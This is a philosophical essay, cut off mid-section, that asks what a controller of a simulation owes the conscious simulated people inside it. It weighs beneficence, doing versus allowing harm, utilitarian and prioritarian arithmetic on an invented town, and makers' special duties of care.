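# What controllers of simulations owe the people inside them

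## Simulated people, their controllers and the question of what is owed

A simulated person is a conscious being with human-like thought and feeling whose mind and surroundings both run on a computer. Such a person would bake simulated bread and quarrel with simulated neighbours, and would really feel hunger and anger. Nobody has made one yet, but one proposed method is whole brain emulation, in which a program copies a particular brain's structure closely enough to reproduce its mind. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, think it plausible that someone will build such a program. Other simulated people might have no biological original.

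The controller is whoever can start, stop, copy, watch or alter a simulation and the people in it, whether or not she built it. Few would defend a controller who tortured those people for fun. It is much less clear whether a controller who could make them happier with almost no effort is obliged to do so.

There are roughly four views of what a controller owes the people in her simulation. Some hold that beneficence, which means benefiting others rather than just not harming them, is a duty whenever it is easy, so she has to help. Others compare her to a parent and say she has a special duty, which a person owes to particular people because of a relationship with them and which goes beyond what strangers can claim. A third view is that she has done enough once everyone has a life worth living, meaning one with more good than bad in it for the person living it. Still others put autonomy first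 and say that people should govern their own lives by their own values and choices. They worry about paternalism, which is interfering with someone without their consent for their own good, and about domination, which is living under another's unchecked power even if the other uses it kindly or never uses it.

### The controller's powers

The controller has several powers that anyone running a computer program has. She can start the simulation, pause it, stop it for good, or save its state and run two copies from the same point. She can also rewind it. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) imagines an operator who skips back a few seconds when something goes wrong and reruns events to avoid the problem. The people inside need not notice any of this, and even a hundred-year pause would leave no gap in their experience.

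Bostrom's operator keeps track of what every person in the simulation believes at every moment. She can change people's surroundings, even in ways that break the physical laws of their world, and she can change their minds directly. Bostrom imagined operators who edit the brain states of anyone who spots a flaw in the simulation, or who cut out parts of a person's mental life and fill the gap with false memories. Presumably, they could also change people's moods and desires.

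No parent, doctor or government has held powers like these, and some ordinary moral habits don't fit them. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, pointed out in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that people can run several instances of an emulation, stop them, delete them and restore them from backups, and that this "confuses many ethical systems". Is deleting one of two identical copies a killing? Does rewinding an hour of misery undo the misery, or only destroy the record of it? *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) asks similar questions about copying a conscious system, switching it off for a while, confining it and surveilling it.

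The same powers weaken the usual excuses for not helping. A government that leaves people poor can often say that the remedy costs too much, that it didn't know, or that meddling might make things worse. A controller who can see everything and change it at a keystroke can seldom plead cost or ignorance. The fear of making things worse is a better excuse, because a society of a thousand people is hard to predict even for someone who can read all their minds. She could try the remedy on a copy first, but the copy would also contain people, and they would have to live through any failure.

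Bostrom noticed that controllers have a self-interested reason to behave well. A controller cannot be certain that her own world is not a simulation, so she has to consider the chance that its controllers will reward or punish her for how she treats the people in her simulation. This reason would disappear if she became sure that nobody was watching, and it doesn't show that she owes the simulated people anything.

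### Whether simulated people would count

A controller can owe simulated people something only if they have moral status, meaning that others owe them consideration for their own sake. By Mary Anne Warren's definition, quoted in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), we also may not treat a being with moral status "in just any way we please". The whole debate about controllers rests on two assumptions, that simulated people could be conscious and that conscious simulated people would have moral status.

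David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, defends both parts in *Reality+*, his book on virtual worlds. He holds that moral status depends on consciousness. His test case is a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless the driver diverts it towards five "zombies", beings as much like humans as possible but with no inner experience. When Chalmers polled people, most said to divert it. He also rejects a narrower view, which he finds in Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, that only the capacity for suffering or enjoyment matters. He considers a conscious being that perceives, thinks, has projects and wants to go on living, but has no pleasant or unpleasant feelings. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill this being to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, simulated people can have claims on a controller that go beyond being spared suffering or given enjoyment.

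Chalmers then argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original, and so the same moral status. It follows that nobody may kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He expects some readers to object to sacrificing a human life for a few computer processes, and he answers by asking them to suppose that we are the ones in the simulation. From our point of view, it would be wrong for our simulators to kill five of us to save one of them, and having the power to do it would not make it acceptable.

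This reversal is effective against anyone who would discount simulated people because of where they live or because their world sits inside another one. It doesn't support the claim that they are conscious, because imagining ourselves as the simulated people already assumes that they have experiences, which is what a sceptic disputes.

Peter Godfrey-Smith offers the best-developed scepticism in this exchange. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), he doubts that experience like ours could exist in many different materials. He favours a picture of the brain in which neurons fire at one another while slower, large-scale electrical oscillations prime or suppress the firing. Exact timing and physical layout matter to both processes. A computer can represent the oscillations by rapidly writing numbers into memory, but representing a process is different from having one, and he sees no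 reason to think that the representation would feel like anything.

Godfrey-Smith also disputes a popular argument for the other side. In it, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. The person behaves as before and never reports that experience is fading, so it probably isn't. He replies that the behaviour would change, because each new part would shift the timing by a millisecond here and there and the shifts would add up. Experience might fade as they accumulated.

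Chalmers (2024) answers in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that brains are noisy, so no brain can depend on perfect timing, and a simulation only has to be human-like. He adds that the parts of a running computer do act on one another, in real patterns of oscillation, and so reproduce the brain's organisation at some level of abstraction. The two men disagree about which level matters for consciousness. The point about noise seems to resolve the worry about timing but not the one about oscillations, since a machine might match human behaviour well enough and still lack whatever physical process produces feeling. Chalmers accepts that biological views like Godfrey-Smith's are serious possibilities.

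These philosophers differ less in their confidence than one might expect. Godfrey-Smith's reply to Chalmers, *Simulation Scenarios*, gives a 10% probability to the view that simulation can produce roughly human-like experience. In the Future of Life Institute's *David Chalmers on reality virtual worlds and the problems of philosophy*, Chalmers gives a probability of more than 50% that conscious human-like simulations are possible. Bradley and Saad, in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), discuss an imaginary whole brain emulation called Emma. They think it reasonable to give a probability of at least 50% that she is conscious and has moral interests, and unreasonable to give less than 1% that her interests matter at least about as much as an ordinary human's.

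Godfrey-Smith also doubts that anyone would go to the trouble of simulating many billions of people, and he puts the chance far below 1%. This matters for whether we are simulated, but very little for what a controller would owe, because a single simulation of a thousand people is enough to raise that question. His 10% does bear on what a controller would owe, though how she should act under that sort of doubt is a separate problem. The arguments about her duties mostly assume that the simulated people do feel.

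### Lem's kingdom in a box

*The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good*, a 1960s story by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, sets out most of the problem. Trurl, a builder of machines, meets a tyrant whose subjects have overthrown him. To console the tyrant without endangering those subjects, Trurl builds him a miniature kingdom in a box, complete with traitors, heroes and tax collectors, and with control knobs for issuing decrees. The tyrant starts by imposing martial law and a special levy. After a minute, which is a year inside the kingdom, he cancels one death sentence and eases the levy, and the tiny people cheer his benevolence.

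Trurl's friend Klapaucius is appalled. Trurl protests that the kingdom is only a model and that its births and beheadings are only electrons moving about. Klapaucius replies that ours are too, and insists that a sufferer is simply one who behaves like a sufferer. Chalmers doesn't need so strong a claim. He asks whether the simulated people are conscious, which is a question about what goes on inside them. A sceptic like Godfrey-Smith could accept that they behave exactly as conscious people would and still deny that they feel.

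The story moves from cruelty to help when the two friends fly back to take the kingdom away from the king. Trurl starts to say that he will destroy the box, but he cannot finish the sentence and suggests an election instead. Klapaucius objects that Trurl programmed the people to be feudal lords or shiftless vassals, so an election would achieve nothing until he had rebuilt their whole society. Trurl asks where changing structures ends and tampering with minds begins. Klapaucius has no answer, and Lem does not make them find one, because by the time they land the little people have broken out, settled the asteroid and put the king into orbit as a moon.

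### Three duties at two moments

The king and Trurl face different demands. One is a duty not to harm, which the king violates every time he turns a knob to have someone beheaded. This duty is hard to deny if simulated people have moral status at all. Chalmers gives the example of an intelligence agency that tortures conscious simulated humans to study their reactions, and he calls this horrific.

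Controllers also have a duty to relieve suffering that is already going on. Butlin and Lappas present a simple argument that we owe it to any being that can suffer to reduce its suffering where we can. A controller might deny that she caused the suffering, but her program produces every pain in the simulation, so it is harder to distinguish doing harm from allowing it in her case than in a passer-by's.

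The most contested duty would be to raise the wellbeing of people whose lives are already tolerable. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it, and theories differ on whether it consists only of happiness. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) argues that if we do live in a simulation, all the badness of our world would appear to reflect the gods' cruelty or callous disregard. Those terms fit a controller who harms people or ignores their pain. Neither obviously fits a controller whose people are doing all right but could be doing better, so if she wrongs them, it must be for some other reason.

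What a controller owes also depends on when she acts. Before the people exist, she is deciding whether to create anyone, and whom. Bostrom considered whether advanced civilisations might come to forbid simulations of their ancestors because of the suffering inside them. He was not convinced, since we tend to think it very good that the human race exists, despite what people have gone through. At this stage the controller also faces the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying that a choice wrongs someone who would never have existed without it. Suppose she picks starting conditions that give some people bad backs, and different conditions would have produced different people. Those with bad backs can't easily complain about her choice, because they wouldn't have existed if she had chosen otherwise.

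Once the people exist, that difficulty no longer applies to most of what the controller might do. A woman in the simulation who has a bad back today will be the same woman tomorrow if the controller fixes it. Copying makes the division less clear, because a controller who starts a second copy of a running simulation already has people to look after and is also bringing more into existence.

### The town

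An invented example makes it easier to see where the four views disagree. A town of 1,000 simulated people is already running. On a scale where 0 is neutral, neither good nor bad for the person living at that level, 950 of them live at 3. The other 50 have chronic pain and live at −4. The controller can make one change, at trivial cost to herself, and she has four to choose from:

1. End the pain, which lifts the 50 to 2.
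2. Improve the harvests, which lifts everyone by 1.
3. Raise everyone's mood by 2.
4. Rewrite people's desires so that they want only what they have, which also raises happiness by 2.

| Change | The 950 | The 50 | Points gained in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| End the pain | 3 | 2 | 300 |
| Improve the harvests | 4 | −3 | 1,000 |
| Raise moods | 5 | −2 | 2,000 |
| Rewrite desires | 5 | −2 | 2,000 |

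In the figures for moods and desires, a point of happiness counts as a point of wellbeing, which not everyone accepts. The totals are also meaningful only if one person's points can be added to another's. On those assumptions, ending the pain does by far the least good of the four changes, but it is the only one that brings the 50 above zero. Anyone who gives priority to relieving suffering will therefore choose it, although it would be the last choice of someone who simply adds up the points.

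Better harvests also differ from higher moods in that they change the town and leave the people to respond to the extra grain as they like. Raising people's moods changes their minds directly, and they would feel the effect whether or not anything in their lives had improved. Rewriting their desires goes further because it changes what they care about, which is what someone would normally consult to find out whether the change was welcome. Trurl's question about structures and minds falls somewhere between raising moods and rewriting desires.

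Chalmers's reversal also helps here. People who imagine living in the town would very likely want an unseen controller to end the pain, and might be glad of the harvests. Far fewer would want her to adjust their desires until they had no complaints, even though that change scores almost seven times as high in the table as ending the pain. Taken literally, the fourth change would also apply to the 50, who would still be in pain, at −2, but would no longer want it to stop.

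## The view that whoever can easily help must help

The obvious thing for the town's controller to do is end the pain of the 50, if only because she could do it so easily. Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) gives the best-known argument that people have a duty to help when they easily can. Singer wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the rest of the world had given about £65 million.

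### Singer's principle

The strong form of Singer's principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of "comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. A sacrifice is comparable if we would have to cause something equally bad, do something wrong in itself or give up an equally important good. The weak form requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything "morally significant". In Singer's example, a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with the child's death.

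The weak form is all that the 50 need:

1. Living in chronic pain is very bad for them.
2. Anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to prevent it.
3. The controller can end the pain without sacrificing anything morally significant.
4. So she ought to end it.

The usual excuses for not helping are weak here. Pressing a key is an even smaller sacrifice than muddying one's clothes. Singer says distance doesn't matter in itself, though he concedes that we may be better placed to judge what people nearby need. That concession gives the controller a reason to help, because she can read the minds of the people in the simulated town, even though nobody can travel there. She also can't count on others to help, since nobody else has access to the machine. Even when others can help, Singer rejects the argument that a man need give no more than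 £5 because £5 from everyone would be enough for the refugees, since not everyone will give £5.

A critic of the conclusion will probably dispute the third step. The controller might have promised the townspeople never to interfere, or a sudden cure might have bad effects that she can't foresee. Either could count as a morally significant sacrifice and so defeat the weak form. The strong form is harder to reject, because the promise or the risk would have to matter about as much as 50 lives of pain.

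Even the strong form covers little beyond pain, however. Singer writes that it requires us only to stop bad things from happening, "and not to promote what is good". The 950 are living at 3, with nothing obviously bad in their lives for the controller to prevent. Singer adds that one might think it good to make other people as happy as possible, but not wrong to leave it undone. An argument for better harvests or higher moods therefore needs a more ambitious second step, that anyone who can improve a life without significant sacrifice ought to do so. Many people who would wade into the pond would hesitate to accept that.

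### Does she do the harm or only allow it?

The controller might object that she never gave anyone chronic pain and has only failed to cure it. Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, so it matters whether she is like the passer-by at the pond, who would only be allowing harm, or more like someone holding the child under water.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot held that people do harm if they start the sequence of events that leads to it, or keep that sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped. They merely allow harm if they remove a barrier to the sequence or fail to step in. A controller who wrote the pain into the program started the sequence. One who inherited the program but pays for its electricity keeps the sequence going, because the pain would stop if she stopped paying.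 A controller can claim to be merely failing to step in only if the machine would keep running without her.

Warren Quinn cared more about what the person wants. He imagined a passenger who could stop a train before it crushes someone tied to the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought this passenger kills, because he wants the train to keep going. If the passenger had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded if someone else had stopped it, he would only be letting the person die. By this test, a controller who keeps the town running because she is studying it, or enjoys watching it, seems to do the harm that her machine does.

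The controller does better on Jonathan Bennett's test, which counts a person as allowing a harm if most of the things she could have done would have led to it anyway. Most of what the controller could do in the next minute, from making tea to pressing the wrong key, would leave the 50 in pain. But this does little to excuse her, because Bennett didn't think the distinction between doing and allowing harm mattered in itself. He thought that killing tends to seem worse than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid, and she could avoid the pain in the town very easily.

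The closest parallel comes from debates in the philosophy of religion about a God who keeps the world in existence from moment to moment. Şen (2022), in *Doing, Allowing, and Occasionalism*, applies three standard accounts of the difference between doing and allowing harm, and concludes that such a God does harm on all three. He also imagines a Provider who keeps two people, the Killer and the Victim, alive on machines. The Provider gives the Killer a gun, firearms training and transport to the Victim's house, and after the shot he keeps the Victim's nervous system working so that the Victim can feel the pain. The Killer pulls the trigger himself, but Şen finds the Provider just as bad as if he had done everything directly. A controller's machine supplies all of these things to the people in a simulation, along with their surroundings.

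Kulesa (2023), in *The doing/allowing distinction in the divine context*, replies that God brings something about only if he acts in order to obtain it. God allows the harms that he foresees but doesn't aim at. This defence doesn't transfer well to a controller. Kulesa accepts that it fails for human agents. If a military drone aimed at terrorists accidentally kills civilians, the military has brought about deaths that it didn't intend. Kulesa adds the condition for God largely because theists want to rule out God's bringing about evil, and nobody has to rule that out for a controller.

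The distinction between causing and allowing harm probably holds up best where people in the town hurt one another. If a man hits his neighbour, his choice comes between the controller's machine and the bruise, and a controller who lets people choose can plausibly say that she only allowed it. But nobody in the town chose the chronic pain. Crummett's *The real advantages of the simulation solution* discusses Barry Dainton's suggestion that if we live in a simulation, apparently natural evils result from wrong actions by the people who created it. That seems a fair description of disease in the town, at least if the controller built the town.

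A controller may have built her simulation long ago and only watched it since. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which someone poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the drinker in the afternoon. According to Nathan Hanna, the poisoner must give the warning even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But she may not run over an innocent person to deliver it, even to save five tea drinkers. So failing to undo one's own earlier harm seems worse than an ordinary failure to help, but not as bad as doing new harm. Whether making people also creates a special duty of care is a separate question.

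None of this shows that the controller harms the 950 by running them at 3 when she could run them at 5. Whether she does depends on whether a missing benefit can count as a harm, and the answer to that depends on the starting point we compare against. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When they described one plan as saving 200 for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble on saving everyone. When they described the same plan as one in which 400 would die, 22% chose it. In ordinary life, we can usually treat what someone already has as the starting point. But the controller chooses the town's starting mood, and it seems wrong that she could owe people less by setting it low.

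This is a decent argument that the 950 have some claim to more, but it isn't decisive. People who fall from 5 to 3 lose something they had built their lives around, while people who have always lived at 3 do not.

### The town's arithmetic

Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the largest total of wellbeing, with everyone's points counting equally. By that standard, raising moods (2,000 points) is much better than ending the pain (300), partly because so few people are in pain. If more than 333 of the thousand had been living at −4, ending their pain, at 6 points each, would have added more.

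Suppose instead that a point gained below zero counts *w* times as much as a point gained above it, where *w* is greater than 1. Ending the pain raises each of the 50 by six points, four below zero and two above, so it scores 200*w* + 100. Raising moods gives each of the 50 two points below zero and each of the 950 two points above, so it scores 100*w* + 1,900. Ending the pain scores higher only if *w* is greater than 18.

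The controller could also leave the existing people alone and add 1,000 new ones at 3, which adds 3,000 points.

| Option | All points equal | Points below zero count 15 times | Points below zero count 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the pain | 300 | 3,100 | 4,100 |
| Improve the harvests | 1,000 | 1,700 | 1,950 |
| Raise moods | 2,000 | 3,400 | 3,900 |
| Add 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

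A different option is best in each column. A weight above 18 is high, because it means giving up 18 points of other people's happiness to spare someone one point of misery. That sounds reasonable for agony but excessive for a mild headache.

Prioritarians, who think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, can favour pain relief without a sharp jump in weight at zero. Suppose that each point counts twice as much as the one above it, and that the point from 3 to 4 counts as 1. Ending the pain then scores 12,600 and raising moods scores 11,025. A ratio of about 1.7 would be enough to put ending the pain ahead. Even small ratios produce large differences because the weights compound. With doubling, the point from −4 to −3 counts 128 times as much as the point from 3 to 4. But creating the newcomers again scores highest, at 14,000, if each new life counts as a rise from 0 to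 3. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't settle whether creating people benefits them.

Some people hold that relieving suffering is more urgent than adding happiness, whatever the totals, so no number of good moods could justify leaving the 50 in pain. This fits what most of us would want if we lived in the town. Suffering can have this priority without being the only thing that matters. Someone who thought *only* suffering mattered would have a reason to stop the program altogether, since that would prevent all future suffering in the town, even though the 950 would lose good lives.

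These contests all depend on the controller being allowed only one change. If she can make several, she can end the pain first and raise moods afterwards. The question is then whether she may ever stop improving things, and total utilitarianism has no obvious stopping point.

### Happier people or more people?

Adding a thousand newcomers would be an odd way to help the town. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) quotes Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". If Narveson is right, the newcomers' 3,000 points give the controller no moral reason to create them.

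Shulman and Bostrom point out that a strict version of this view implies we have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, and they expect most people to reject it for that reason. A milder version gives extra weight to people who already exist. Another gives us strong reasons not to create bad lives but no matching reasons to create good ones.

Giving extra weight to existing people might not be enough to put them first when a controller can create new ones so easily. If a newcomer's point counted for only a tenth of an existing person's, 1,000 newcomers would still add 300, the same as ending the pain, and 10,000 would bring the total back to 3,000. Someone who thinks the 50 should come first therefore needs either a limit on how much new lives can add in total or a view on which creating them isn't a way of helping at all.

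*Abolition and the Simulation Argument* (Lyons, 2013) describes the "abolitionist" view of David Pearce, a British utilitarian philosopher, that humans have a strong ethical imperative to work towards ending suffering in all sentient life through what he calls "paradise engineering". Pearce wouldn't necessarily stop at ending suffering. Shulman and Bostrom mention his proposal that engineers could make biological minds run on "gradients of bliss" instead of the present range from pain to pleasure. A controller could do something similar by raising everyone in the town by 5. The 50 would then live at 1 and the 950 at 8, so nobody would be below zero and the gap between the groups would stay the same. Whether raising someone's mood really improves their life is a separate dispute.

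Lyons asks what an abolitionist would owe simulated people. Would the abolitionist have to create a vast population of them who suffered as little as possible? Would she have to give them long, perhaps immortal, lives of bliss? Should she create as many as she could, so that suffering became statistically rarer?

He doesn't answer these questions, but the last has a fairly clear answer. A thousand happy newcomers would cut the share of people in pain from 5% to 2.5% without easing anybody's pain, and an abolitionist wants the suffering to end. Lyons is more confident that a society that accepted Pearce's view would not simulate an era like ours, because an accurate simulation would have to include the wars and the torture. That is a reason not to create miserable people, but it doesn't establish a duty to create blissful ones.

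### People who gain more than we do

Some simulated people might be far better than humans at turning resources into wellbeing. Shulman and Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries", a politer name for the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster". Nozick imagined a creature that gains so much from other people's losses that utilitarians would seem to have to sacrifice everyone to it.

They describe nine ways in which such beings could arise. One is low running costs. If the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. Another is speed, since faster hardware could pack thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Stronger pleasures may also be possible, because an engineer wouldn't have to copy the imbalance between pain and pleasure that evolved in animals. A few moments in a fire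 can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, whereas no single meal improves those chances nearly as much, so natural selection would tend to make injuries hurt more than meals delight.

On a simple utilitarian view, if super-beneficiaries already existed, we ought to give them all our resources and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom don't recommend this. They note that many other theories treat giving away your own possessions as going beyond duty, and they suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer.

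The duty to help may not stay easy to meet if the simulated people are super-beneficiaries, who get more well-being from the same resources than ordinary humans do. A controller may need only a keystroke to help them, but the computing power costs money, and she could always spend more on it. If they gain more from a unit of electricity than she gains from a hot dinner, total utilitarianism would eventually require her to give up the dinner to buy them more electricity.

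Singer's principle is better protected against this because it covers only the prevention of bad things, and people who are already in bliss may have nothing bad in their lives to prevent. But Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to push operators to frequently erase digital minds and replace them with newer ones. Dying when one could have lived much longer might be a serious deprivation, so even blissful people could have strong claims to more running time under Singer's principle.

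### Wrong, or only mean?

If the controller wrongs the 50 by doing nothing, they can resent her and demand that she help, and an outsider might be justified in making her help. If her inaction only shows an unattractive character, they can think badly of her but cannot demand her help.

Immanuel Kant held that beneficence is an imperfect duty. It requires a person to adopt other people's happiness as an end but leaves her some choice about whom to help, when and how much, whereas a perfect duty, such as the duty not to make lying promises, rules out particular acts. He argued that nobody can consistently will a world in which everyone ignores other people's needs, because each of us will sometimes need help. The controller may never need anything from the townspeople, but she will need help from somebody, so the argument applies to her too.

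Readers of Kant disagree about how much choice he meant to leave people about helping. The usual reason for leaving any is that people have limited means and lives of their own to lead. That reason hardly applies to the controller, who only has to press a key. She may still care about the townspeople's happiness if she passes up one chance to raise their moods, but if she does so every day for thirty years, it becomes hard to believe that their happiness is one of her ends at all. Kant's view can therefore condemn her inaction over the thirty years without identifying a particular day on which she did something wrong.

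Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. The standard examples involve risk or sacrifice, such as running into a burning building to save a stranger. It is harder to see how an act that requires no sacrifice could be beyond duty, because the person who refuses lacks that excuse. One answer is that nobody has a claim to the help. For example, a woman with a spare concert ticket might throw it away rather than give it to the student next door, who would have loved to go. She would be mean, but it sounds too strong to say that she wronged him, since he had no claim to the ticket. Some philosophers call acts that are bad but not wrong suberogatory.

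Leaving the 950 contented people at 3 may be a case like this. The comparison is imperfect because the controller's machine produces every mood in the town, whereas the student's ordinary moods don't depend on his neighbour.

Leaving the 50 in pain is different. Suppose the student is screaming in agony and the woman has a spare painkiller that would stop the pain. If she throws it away, she is callous, but it would be strange to deny that he also has a complaint against her. Her callousness explains why she did it and doesn't make it less wrong. The claim that an unhelpful controller shows *only* a failing of character is reasonable for harvests and moods but weak for chronic pain.

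Even an undemanding standard of decency supports roughly the same conclusion. *Theodicy and the simulation hypothesis*, an essay on whether our own world could have good simulators, sets out the argument that a good simulator would create beings with more bliss than we have. But it defines a good person only as someone who doesn't cause others substantial harm without a strong enough justification. A controller who gave her simulated people little bliss could still meet that definition, but not if her machine inflicted pain on them for no good reason.

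Singer thinks we have drawn the line between duty and charity in the wrong place. In his view, it is wrong to buy clothes we don't need instead of giving the money to famine relief, so giving it isn't generous. J. O. Urmson suggests that duties forbid conduct that would make life together intolerable. Singer replies that this may explain why a society punishes theft and tolerates indifference to distant strangers, but it doesn't justify the difference. A controller's own society could get along well while she neglected the people in her machine, so her neglect might never violate a duty of the kind Urmson describes.

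Singer, however, uses "obligation" to mean only what someone ought to do. He can therefore conclude that the controller acts wrongly without showing that the 50 in particular have a right to her help. If they do have that right, it must have some other basis.

### Does the view ask too much?

Critics often object that Singer's principle is too demanding. He accepts that, given the state of the world, we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering. In its strong form, the principle might require people to keep giving until giving more would cause themselves and their dependants as much suffering as it prevented. Singer takes this as a criticism of our ordinary standards. He says most people are self-interested and won't do all they ought to, but that this is no evidence that they needn't do it.

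A more moderate reply is that people may give some extra weight to their own lives and projects, so they must spend some of their time helping others, but not all of it. This is a sensible limit for someone who has to choose between famine relief and her children's education. But it doesn't excuse a controller who could help by pressing a key, because that would take almost nothing away from her own life and projects.

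The objection is stronger if she has to help the townspeople one case at a time. Among a thousand people, some will always have bad backs, bereavements or unhappy marriages, and reading all those minds would leave her no time for anything else. But she could write a routine, perhaps in an afternoon, that ends severe pain automatically. Help with bereavements and unhappy marriages is harder to automate, so a limit on her time would matter in those cases.

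Sidgwick and Urmson worried that people who face an impossible moral code will abandon it altogether. If controllers might do the same, that favours requiring them to end severe pain rather than to maximise happiness. Singer answers that what a society demands changes what people are willing to do. A man who gives 5% of his income looks very generous where nobody expects more, but perhaps less so elsewhere. Singer adds that the worry concerns only what we should require of others. It therefore doesn't excuse a controller who has thought of writing the routine but hasn't written it.

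## The view that making or controlling people creates a special duty of care

If the 50 townspeople in pain have a right to the controller's help, that right may come from her relationship to them. The passer-by at the pond is a stranger to the drowning child and would owe the same help to any other child. But a controller who made the townspeople, or who has charge of them, may owe them things that she owes to nobody else.

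Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that makers do owe more. They are writing about "human-grade" artificial intelligences, which reason as people do and can feel joy and suffering, a description that also fits simulated people. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why.
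2. Some possible artificial beings wouldn't differ from humans in any relevant way.
3. So those beings would deserve about as much consideration as human strangers.
4. Whoever makes such a being is responsible for its existence and, usually, for many of its features.
5. That responsibility gives the being a claim on its maker that strangers don't ordinarily have to the same degree.

Anyone who grants that simulated people have moral status will probably accept the argument through step 3, but step 5 is harder to accept. Schwitzgebel and Garza defend it by comparing the choice to make such a being with the choice to have a child, and they reject the reply that creatures already owe their makers their existence. They say that someone who intentionally makes a person takes on the burden of supporting that person, or at least of providing "a fair shot of leading a satisfactory existence".

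Designers have more responsibility for a being's features than parents have for a child's. Parents have only a rough influence on whether a child turns out cheerful, but a designer might be able to choose a being's default level of happiness. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this would make her directly responsible, to a substantial degree, for its joy and suffering. If the mood of the 950 depends on a number in a file, the controller can't blame their gloom on bad luck, as the parents of a gloomy teenager can.

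In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of very tentative claims, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that a parent has at least two reasons not to harm her own child: the child's moral status, which gives everybody a reason, and the parental relationship, which gives a reason to her in particular. A controller can likewise have extra duties to the townspeople even though their lives count for exactly as much as anyone else's.

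### Employer, parent or god

Schwitzgebel and Garza offer three familiar relationships as partial models of what a maker owes: employer and employee, parent and child, and god and creature.

They think the employer model is too weak in most cases. It could fit an artificial being able to survive on its own that entered the relationship willingly. An employer has to provide safe conditions and the agreed pay, but nobody expects her to cure her employees' arthritis. The people in the town never agreed to the relationship and can't leave it, so a controller who offered them an employer's standard of care would be relying on an agreement those people never made.

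The parent model fits best when a being couldn't survive without its maker's support and the maker shapes its basic features as it grows. A parent has to feed and protect her child and prepare it for life. She still has these duties if the child becomes expensive.

Some makers would be very unlike parents. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that creates the emulation Emma for its own purposes and has no plan to love her or to promote her happiness for her sake. OpenMind can foresee that it will harm her by reshaping her goals to suit its own, that the reshaping won't be mainly for her benefit, and that it will last many millennia of her mental processing. These differences make OpenMind's conduct worse than ordinary procreation. It is hard to see how they could reduce what it owes her, since a man who has a son only because he needs a farmhand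 still has to feed the boy.

The god model may be the best one for a person who, like the town's controller, has profound control over both a being's features and its environment. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine someone with much the same powers over a world of conscious "Sims". If the Sims have a word for "god", it might literally refer to their controller. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that this controller would have the obligations of a god, probably including one to make sure that the Sims don't suffer needlessly.

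They admit they assume that gods have obligations to their creatures, which some religious traditions deny. They cite stories about careless creators in support, including Lem's and Mark Twain's *The Chronicle of Young Satan*. Twain's Satan makes a crowd of tiny people out of clay, crushes two of them for quarrelling and keeps talking. Most readers will agree that he shouldn't have killed them. But the story supports only a duty not to treat creatures as disposable, and it would support that duty just as well if the little people had been only moderately happy beforehand.

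A duty to prevent needless suffering is much weaker than a duty to make people happier. It clearly covers the 50, unless someone can say what their pain is for, but it doesn't obviously cover the 950. Schwitzgebel and Garza's other standards are similar. A designer must avoid features that would doom a being to "pointless misery", and mustn't be cavalier about features that affect its chances of meaningful work, good relationships and creative achievement. A designer could think hard about all this and still settle on a town that lives at 3, but she would need a considered reason for choosing 3 over 5.

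### Where the duty might come from

Most parents caused their child to exist and undertook to look after it, and the child depends on them. A controller of a simulation can easily meet some of these conditions without the others, so it matters which of them creates the duty of care.

The case for causation appeals to Schwitzgebel's principle that people have a special obligation to clean up messes they helped create, which he applies to artificial beings generally. *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences*, a blog post replying to him, quotes the principle and broadly agrees with it. The principle works well for the chronic pain but less well for the 950, because a contented life at 3 is harder to call a mess.

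Adoption supports the view that a special duty of care comes from agreeing to take it on. Adoptive parents didn't cause their child to exist, but they owe the child what any other parents would, presumably because they agreed to be its parents. Agreement can also explain why one person has the duty when several could have taken it on.

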